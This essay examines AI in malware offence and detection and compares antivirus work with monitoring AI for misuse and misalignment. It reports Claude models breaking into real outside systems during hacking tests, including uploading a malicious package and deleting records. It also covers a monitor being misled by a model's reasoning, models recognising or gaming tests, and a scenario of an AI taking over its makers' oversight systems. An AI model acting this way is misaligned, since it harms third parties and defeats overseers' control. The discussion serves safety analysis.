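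That file also shows why a count of files, such as 12 out of 405, doesn't measure danger. One file can reach thousands of people while hundreds of others reach nobody. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, all built within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests that a language model helped.

A bigger problem is that a vendor's records don't include the malware it missed. Unit 42 started from a list of files already identified as malicious and linked to AI. It could have found a listed file that ran without an alert, and it found none, which is some evidence of effective detection. But the list leaves out malware that nobody has discovered, as well as malware whose writer used AI without leaving a trace. The latter may make up most malware written with AI, since finished programs seldom show how their code was produced.

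The method is especially weak against the kind of attacker Anthropic described. Unit 42 searched by *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash completely. If a group rebuilds its malware for each operation, the version on the victim's computer has a different hash from the one on the list, and the search misses it. The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, while Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

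The two accounts are compatible because they cover different attackers. Unit 42 looked at typical samples, mostly from people who were experimenting, while Anthropic looked at GTG-20006, a capable group with the persistence of a state actor. Unit 42's findings are somewhat reassuring for a company worried about ordinary criminals, but Anthropic's account is more relevant to a Ukrainian ministry.

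Google's researchers have been less reassuring than Unit 42 about malware in use. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were already using new AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while they run. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early trials to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Both reports are consistent with Unit 42's count, because a few real operations can exist alongside hundreds of harmless demonstrations.

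### What attackers ask AI to do

AI companies can see malware writers at work, which antivirus companies can't. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to develop malware, and 64.7% had used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

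These percentages cover only people whom Anthropic caught, and the researchers left out accounts they knew too little about to classify. The figures don't show what share of all malware writers use AI, or whether the malware worked. Still, they help explain how malware development can be so common among these accounts when Unit 42 found so few samples in use, since asking for malware is easy and many people who ask for it never use it against a victim.

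Requests to develop tools fell by 12% from the first half of the year to the second, while searches for accounts on systems the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection of misuse may explain part of that increase.

A year ago, experts still disagreed about whether AI could run an attack rather than just help with one. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described what the company believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Anthropic attributed it to hackers sponsored by the Chinese government, who had used its coding agent, Claude Code.

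*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects objections from sceptical independent researchers. The hackers targeted about 30 or more organisations but succeeded against only a few, and they used common open-source tools that defenders already knew. Anthropic said that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, which would seriously hinder an attacker. Several researchers said that agents couldn't yet do long tasks without human help, and complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims.

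The complaint about missing detail was fair, and it also applies to the September 2026 report. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful its models appear, and almost nobody else can see the evidence. Later events have weakened the objection about ability. In one of the newer cases, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same summer. Murray, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also had questions about the 2025 report but judged, more accurately, that defenders would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay weak.

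### A language model as malware analyst

Defenders have the same models. The most thorough way to judge a suspect program is *reverse engineering*, which means working out from the finished program what its code does. It takes an expert, often for a long time, and there are far more suspicious files than experts. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced a prototype agent that does this work by itself:

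1. Automated tools identify the type of file, its structure and the parts that deserve attention.
2. Further tools reconstruct the paths that the program can take as it runs.
3. The language model goes through the program function by function (a function is a block of code with its own job). It calls on tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something more readable, and summarises what each important function does.
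4. Each finding goes into a log together with the evidence for it.
5. A checking tool compares the claims in the draft report with that log, drawing on statements from human experts.
6. The system writes its final report and classifies the program as malicious or harmless.

Ire gets no information about where the file came from. Microsoft tested it twice:

| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
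|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 83% | 2% | 98% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 26% | 4% | 89% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware, and attackers use flawed or malicious ones to get around security software. The test on drivers was the easier of the two. The harder one used files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for a human expert. These files were also newer than the language model's training data, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

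Ire detected only 26% of the malicious files, but all the files would otherwise have waited for expert review. The published rates imply that a little over half of the files were malicious, which means Ire correctly flagged about 580 malicious files, wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones and missed about 1,600 malicious ones. If experts started with the flagged files, nearly nine out of ten of those would turn out to be malware.

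Ire would be useless as a general scanner. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, a 26% detection rate and a 4% false alarm rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms for every real detection. Ire makes sense as a last step, after cheaper tools have removed almost all the harmless files. These figures come from 2025 language models. Models have improved a great deal since, so I expect a newer version to do better.

 

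Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026) reports that Ire judged a variant of a known spying program malicious in a single run. Only 1 of 72 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file on 28 May, and 7 of 70 did a week later. Ire's description of the program's behaviour matched another company's published analysis of a related sample. But Microsoft's team had found the file by searching for programs that behaved like that sample, so it already had good reason to expect malware. One success on a file chosen this way isn't enough to estimate how often Ire is right.

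The file also contained a function whose misleading name suggested that the program intercepted network traffic. Ire noted the name as suspicious but didn't claim that any interception took place. Microsoft points out that suggestive text inside a program can bias a language model's verdict. Some malware now carries material meant to disrupt analysis by AI. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, a guide for professionals, Zeltser (2026) lets an AI agent plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but leaves a human to verify the findings and answer for the conclusions.

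Little evidence is available on how Ire performs in daily use. Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, states that the system "will ship" inside Defender, the company's security software, but gives no deployment figures.

### Checking the answer

Microsoft notes that malware analysis has no automatic test of whether a verdict is correct, which may matter more than any of these rates. Only an expert's review can settle it, and defenders are short of experts. GTG-20006's agents had a much easier task because a security product either flagged the new build or didn't, and an agent that can measure its own success can work unattended for as long as its owner wants.

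This is a problem for Schneier's argument that AI should help defence more than offence because defence relies more on people. AI can replace an analyst's labour only to the extent that somebody can trust the result without redoing the work.

*Trident*, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, avoids part of the problem. The researchers first gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro records of what 1,000 programs had done in a sandbox and asked which programs were malicious. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. One of these had changed the computer's internet settings, which Gemini labelled suspicious. When the researchers wrote a rule to detect that behaviour, it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

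That experiment suggested a better use for the model. Nobody can automatically check a verdict on an unknown file, but anyone with a collection of harmless programs can check a rule. The researchers therefore had the model write rules:

1. Gemini read the sandbox records of 4,307 malicious programs and wrote 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour.
2. The researchers ran the rules on the 7,006 harmless programs and threw out every rule that flagged even one of them, along with rules that didn't work properly. That left 8,648.
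3. They grouped rules that described the same behaviour, which gave about 2,400 groups.
4. A new program that matches no rule counts as harmless, and one that matches more than six groups counts as malicious. For anything in between, Gemini reads the record and decides.

The full system adds a conventional learned detector that uses static features. It asks Gemini for its own verdict only when that detector and the rules disagree, and Gemini's verdict then decides the result. The last column of this table gives the calculated precision if one file in 10,000 is malicious.

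| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone (1,000 programs) | 96.2% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Rules, with Gemini for unclear cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 4% |
| Static detector | 93.6% | 0.10% | 9% |
| Static detector, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 11% |
| Full system | 96.4% | 0.03% | 24% |

The detection rates are close together, and Gemini alone has one of the highest, but the false alarm rates differ by a factor of almost 300. At a realistic base rate, Gemini alone would raise about 900 false alarms for each real detection, compared with about three for the full system.

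The rules also remained effective on newer malware. Over a year of newer samples, the static detector's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the full system's score was the same at the end as at the start. In the last month of the test, the static detector missed 15% of the malware from families it had trained on and 27% from new families. The rules, with Gemini's help, missed 3% and 17%. New families often reuse old techniques, so a rule written for one kind of malware can catch another. The full system did slightly better than a static detector retrained every month with experts' help, and it needed no new labels.

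The researchers suspect that the model's general knowledge explains part of this. In one collection of sandbox records, the name "Spotify" appeared in 3% of the programs, and all of those programs were malicious. A conventional detector would learn to treat the name as a warning sign, but a language model can already identify Spotify as a music service.

All of this malware dates from 2020 or earlier, so it might have been in Gemini's training data. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had a closely related model write rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules detected 93.9%, almost the same as before, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had no new harmless programs, so the low false alarm rate is untested on current software.

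The main weakness is the sandbox. Most of the malware that the rules missed had left very short records, often because it crashed or because it detected the sandbox and did nothing. The static detector catches some of this malware. Kaya and colleagues found that behavioural detectors trained in sandboxes did far worse on customers' computers, and nobody has yet shown that rules from a language model avoid this drop. The malware in these tests also came from people who had never heard of the system, so the scores don't show how well the system would detect malware altered to evade it.

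### Which delays AI can shorten

Running a program in a sandbox can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, half a million new malicious files a day would occupy more than 1,700 sandboxes around the clock, not counting harmless files. A large company could afford that, though *Trident* suggests using cheaper methods for the easy cases. Five minutes is also less than the 24 minutes that defenders would need in the invented example, so automated analysis could in principle keep up with hourly rebuilding.

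But analysis is only one step in getting a signature to customers. Somebody first has to capture the malware, and afterwards the signature has to be distributed. The spying program that Ire examined was already on VirusTotal, where any of the scanning companies could have studied it, but a week later 63 of 70 scanners still didn't flag it. Faster analysis would help a lot in cases like this.

Faster rebuilding would help attackers much less with malware that goes to a few carefully chosen victims. In Mandiant's espionage cases from 2025, the median intruder stayed hidden for 122 days. If defenders take that long to find the first copy, malware that takes five days to rebuild is already undetected 96% of the time, and rebuilding it in an hour adds only four percentage points. Cutting the analysis time from two days to five minutes would also make almost no difference. The speed of rebuilding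 and analysis matters most for malware that defenders find quickly, which includes nearly everything that spreads widely.

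## Does the malware record apply to AI watching AI?

An antivirus company examines files that strangers wrote and sent to other people's computers. An AI company that monitors its own models is in a better position in some ways and a worse one in others. The table compares the two positions for misuse (a person directs the AI to do harm) and misalignment (the AI pursues aims its makers did not intend).

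| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the surroundings | Better, if the attacker uses the company's computers | Better |
| Attacker's chance to rehearse in private | Better | Better, though training can act as a rehearsal |
| What the defender can inspect | Every message, but not the purpose | Much better |
| Failures the defender can survive | Similar for most crimes | Possibly much worse |
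| Rarity of the bad event | Similar | Worse |
| Flaws shared by watcher and watched | Similar | Worse |
| Trust in the watcher itself | Similar | Worse |

AI misuse is similar enough to malware that most of the malware record applies. A defender against misaligned AI has some advantages that no antivirus company had, but may also need a far lower failure rate.

### Watching for misuse

An antivirus program has to run on the victim's computer, where malware can interfere with it. According to Anthropic, GTG-20006, the espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, also used malware that stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates. A customer can't interfere this way with an AI company's monitor, which runs on the company's own machines. The company also sees every request and can close the account. But it has none of these advantages if the attacker downloads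 an open model and runs it elsewhere.

Malware writers can buy an antivirus product and test against it in private. With a hosted model, every test passes through the provider's systems, so testing can expose the attacker. Even so, Anthropic writes that the more sophisticated attackers "continuously test our safeguards". The provider benefits only if it recognises the tests, and a successful test may look like ordinary use.

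The monitor has access to the whole conversation but not to the customer's purpose. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies for reporting flaws in their systems, after breaking into the same companies and extorting them. Finding a flaw takes much the same technical work whether the person plans to report it or exploit it. Antivirus software has a milder version of this problem with legitimate administration tools, which attackers also use, but a program that steals passwords is malicious whoever wrote it.

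Knowing who owns an account doesn't show whether it is being used maliciously either. In another case, attackers stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Criminal accounts are probably about as rare as malicious files, so most of the accounts flagged by even a good monitor would belong to innocent customers. An account provides more evidence than a file because the company can watch it for weeks, but the harm may be done sooner. Anthropic describes a break-in at a software company that went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours.

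Most such crimes are survivable, and the company can use one case to recognise the next. Biological and chemical weapons are the main exception. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (a learned detector) used to monitor for misuse in this area. The gap doesn't mean that anyone exploited it. If a malware scanner failed for that long, customers with infected computers would complain and testing laboratories would publish bad scores, but an AI company may see no sign of the misuse its monitor misses.

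Anthropic's threat report doesn't provide a detection rate, because it covers operations that the company found and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 and can't count the ones it missed. For the same reason, the company's statement that it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, has two possible explanations. The safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have gone unnoticed. Trials in which the testers know in advance which activity is malicious, like those used for antivirus products, would help to tell these apart.

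### Four break-ins during tests

Misalignment is harder to study because there are few clear examples. The best-documented ones became public in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September.

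All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes what they did:

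- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
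- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September, it regretted using Claude's writing to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the incident, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

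Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

The finding of no concealment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorised actions.

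Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four break-ins. That supports LeCun's complaint about badly designed sandboxes and fits the malware record, in which barriers between networks often did more than detection. But isolation failed here because of an ordinary mistake.

### Watching for misalignment

An AI company owns the computers its model runs on, decides what the model can reach, and can stop a run or retrain the model. An antivirus company has no such control over a virus writer. But the model starts out inside the defences, and the company often has to give it passwords and access to get useful work from it. Control also doesn't guarantee quick discovery. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 until August.

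The greatest advantage over malware detection is probably that the defender can inspect more. A malware analyst can't ask a virus why it did something, but Anthropic questioned its models, reran their decisions with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. These methods have limits, as Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its behaviour, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5 hid the break-in.

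A misaligned model doesn't normally have a private copy of the monitor to practise on, but training can unintentionally have a similar effect. Developers score a model's behaviour many times and reinforce whatever scores well, including behaviour that merely looks good to the scorer. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, much as some malware does nothing in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

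Severe misbehaviour also appears to be extremely rare so far, which makes it hard to find. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents, which consisted of seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about one bad run in 69 million. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless run in a million would still raise about 69 false alarms for every real case.

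There may have been more than seven bad runs. The search found all four known incidents, but even if those were a random sample, a method that misses half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so the search would probably have missed a model that misbehaved without it.

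Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, caught two incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5. They missed it because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

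These results are encouraging overall, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the tests. Like a scanner's score on last month's malware, the results don't show how well AI monitors would catch new incidents.

The miss shows a weakness that a signature scanner doesn't have, since persuasive text can't change the result of a byte comparison. Microsoft has warned of a similar problem in malware analysis, where misleading text inside a program can bias the AI analysing it. The monitor and the model made the same mistake at the same time, but one case can't establish whether the monitor shared the model's bias or just accepted what it read.

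Mistakes that a monitor shares with the model it watches can matter more than the monitor's average score. Suppose a model makes a certain harmful misjudgement in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses 1% of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, one task in 100,000 ends in unnoticed harm. If the monitor makes the same misjudgement in half of those cases, unnoticed harm is 50 times as common, at one task in 2,000. A test on other kinds of harm wouldn't reveal the problem. The ten antivirus engines in the Michigan study had a milder form of this problem and missed far more samples together than independent engines would have.

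Antivirus software can do a lot of damage by mistake, as CrowdStrike's did, but it has no aims of its own, whereas a monitor built from a capable AI model might. If the monitor went through the same training as the model it watches, a flaw in that training could affect both. The four incidents provide no evidence of this. Each involved a single model working alone, and Anthropic found no coordination.

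However, companies will find it hard to avoid relying on AI monitors. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would take people about 770,000 hours at five minutes each, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. People can check samples of the monitor's verdicts, but the bad event is so rare that a sample of the runs the monitor cleared will almost never contain one.

The most important difference may be how many failures a defender can survive. Malware victims usually recovered, and defenders learned from the attacks. Recovering and learning were also possible after the four break-ins, but it is less clear what Anthropic knows how to correct. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the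 environment was simulated, so their rates may not apply to real systems. Still, Anthropic found no single root cause, whereas an antivirus company that has captured a virus can normally stop that exact virus for good.

A much more capable AI might not give the defender a chance to learn from mistakes. If the defender missed a single attack and the AI took control of the systems its makers use to monitor and retrain it, they could lose control of it permanently. Reacting quickly and learning from past failures did a lot to limit the damage from malware, but neither would help in that case.

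### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Part of the argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present in all situations but still undiscovered. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It is more confident in its safeguards against misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations.

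METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

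This was a fairly light review, in which Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's evidence using only the internal version of its report and collected none of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Under a separate agreement, already announced in Anthropic's September assessment, METR is to investigate the four break-ins with wide access to transcripts and staff.

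A risk that is low only because capabilities are limited can rise quickly. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions mean outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

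Outsiders would have trouble checking such claims even with full access because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Antivirus laboratories disagree by more than 20 percentage points, but they can at least compare samples and methods to look for the reason.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

In the study of conflict, the *offence-defence balance* is how much easier it is to attack than to defend, or the reverse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considers how AI might change each.

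Attackers need only one success, but to get it they must pass every layer of defence. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed eventually. AI could strengthen the layers, but it could also make attempts easier, and the balance between attack and defence depends on which effect is larger.

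Lohn concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, adds in its summary of the research that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, because they can impose delays and obstacles. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed", since it requires AI to reliably do the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders to keep up with newly discovered flaws. An AI company can impose delays on its own models, for example by holding a risky action until a monitor has checked it. However, Lohn's list of 18 arguments doesn't show how much each one matters, and Lohn describes the evaluations as preliminary.

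*Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that attackers have the advantage because defenders have to find every flaw while attackers need only one, and because a fix can take months to reach all users. It adds that a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine, and that nobody knows how to defend against weapons a superhuman AI might invent. PauseAI therefore concludes that people shouldn't build the technology.

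The claim that attackers need only one flaw leaves out other layers of defence, such as restricted privileges and backups. PauseAI's own discussion of fake media also includes a defence that doesn't rely on detection. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough, but digital signatures could show where genuine material came from. If nobody can predict what a superhuman AI would invent, its inventions might help defenders too. PauseAI's case is much stronger for harm that can't be undone, because a defence developed afterwards would be too late.

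Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In some contests, including the search for software flaws, they argued that growing investment favours attack at first and defence later. A simple example with invented numbers shows why. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker needs one that the defender missed:

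chance that the attacker has a usable flaw = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When neither side can find many flaws, attackers have few to exploit. As both improve, attackers begin to find flaws that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find and fix nearly all flaws. AI that helps both sides equally could therefore make computers less safe for some years and then much safer.

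The later improvement depends on defenders fixing flaws as fast as they find them, and on new software not adding flaws faster than that. The model also probably doesn't apply to monitors. A finished program has a limited number of flaws, so defenders can in principle remove them all. But Cohen proved that every malware detector gets some program wrong, and this remains true after its makers correct its known mistakes. Monitors may improve a great deal, but the argument gives more reason to invest in secure software and in sandboxes that models can't break out of.

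A more relaxed view is that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Deaths in war per head of population show almost no long-term trend from 1400 to 2013. This may be because attackers also have to defend themselves, so a change that favours attack may not favour any particular side. On this view, people who expect AI to upset the balance need strong evidence.

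But the amount of damage is a poor measure of the balance, because people adjust what they put at risk. Businesses moved online partly because strong encryption made it safe enough. With weaker encryption, the internet might have been much smaller and still have suffered only modest damage. Long-run averages also hide large swings. Deaths in war have ranged from about 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, and a single swing could be disastrous even if the average later recovered. A civilisation that had destroyed itself wouldn't be keeping records, so we should expect existing records to show some stability.

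Computer security has had such a swing. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. Healey worked at an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week because of the Slammer worm. The period ended partly because Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months and retrained its staff to write secure software. If the balance was stable over the longer run, keeping it stable took a lot of expensive work.

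Healey expects AI to bring back something like those years, because it finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. He reports that the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a fix. Rapid7's median of five days measures the time until a flaw enters a government list, not until its first confirmed use, but it is also much shorter than 243 days.

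Healey thinks AI may eventually find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the later rows of the table suggest the same. He is gloomier about the near term. The best reply is that AI can also write and test fixes, so repairs needn't stay as slow as they are now. But he notes that people still have to check that a fix won't break anything and persuade their organisations to install it. Factory equipment, hospital devices and home routers often fall outside the usual defences.

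He expects the early benefits to go to the best-funded security teams and to customers of a few large AI companies and platforms. Those customers would depend on politics as well as technology, as the US government showed when it briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They would also share the weaknesses of the same few systems, a danger Cohen warned computer users about in the 1980s.
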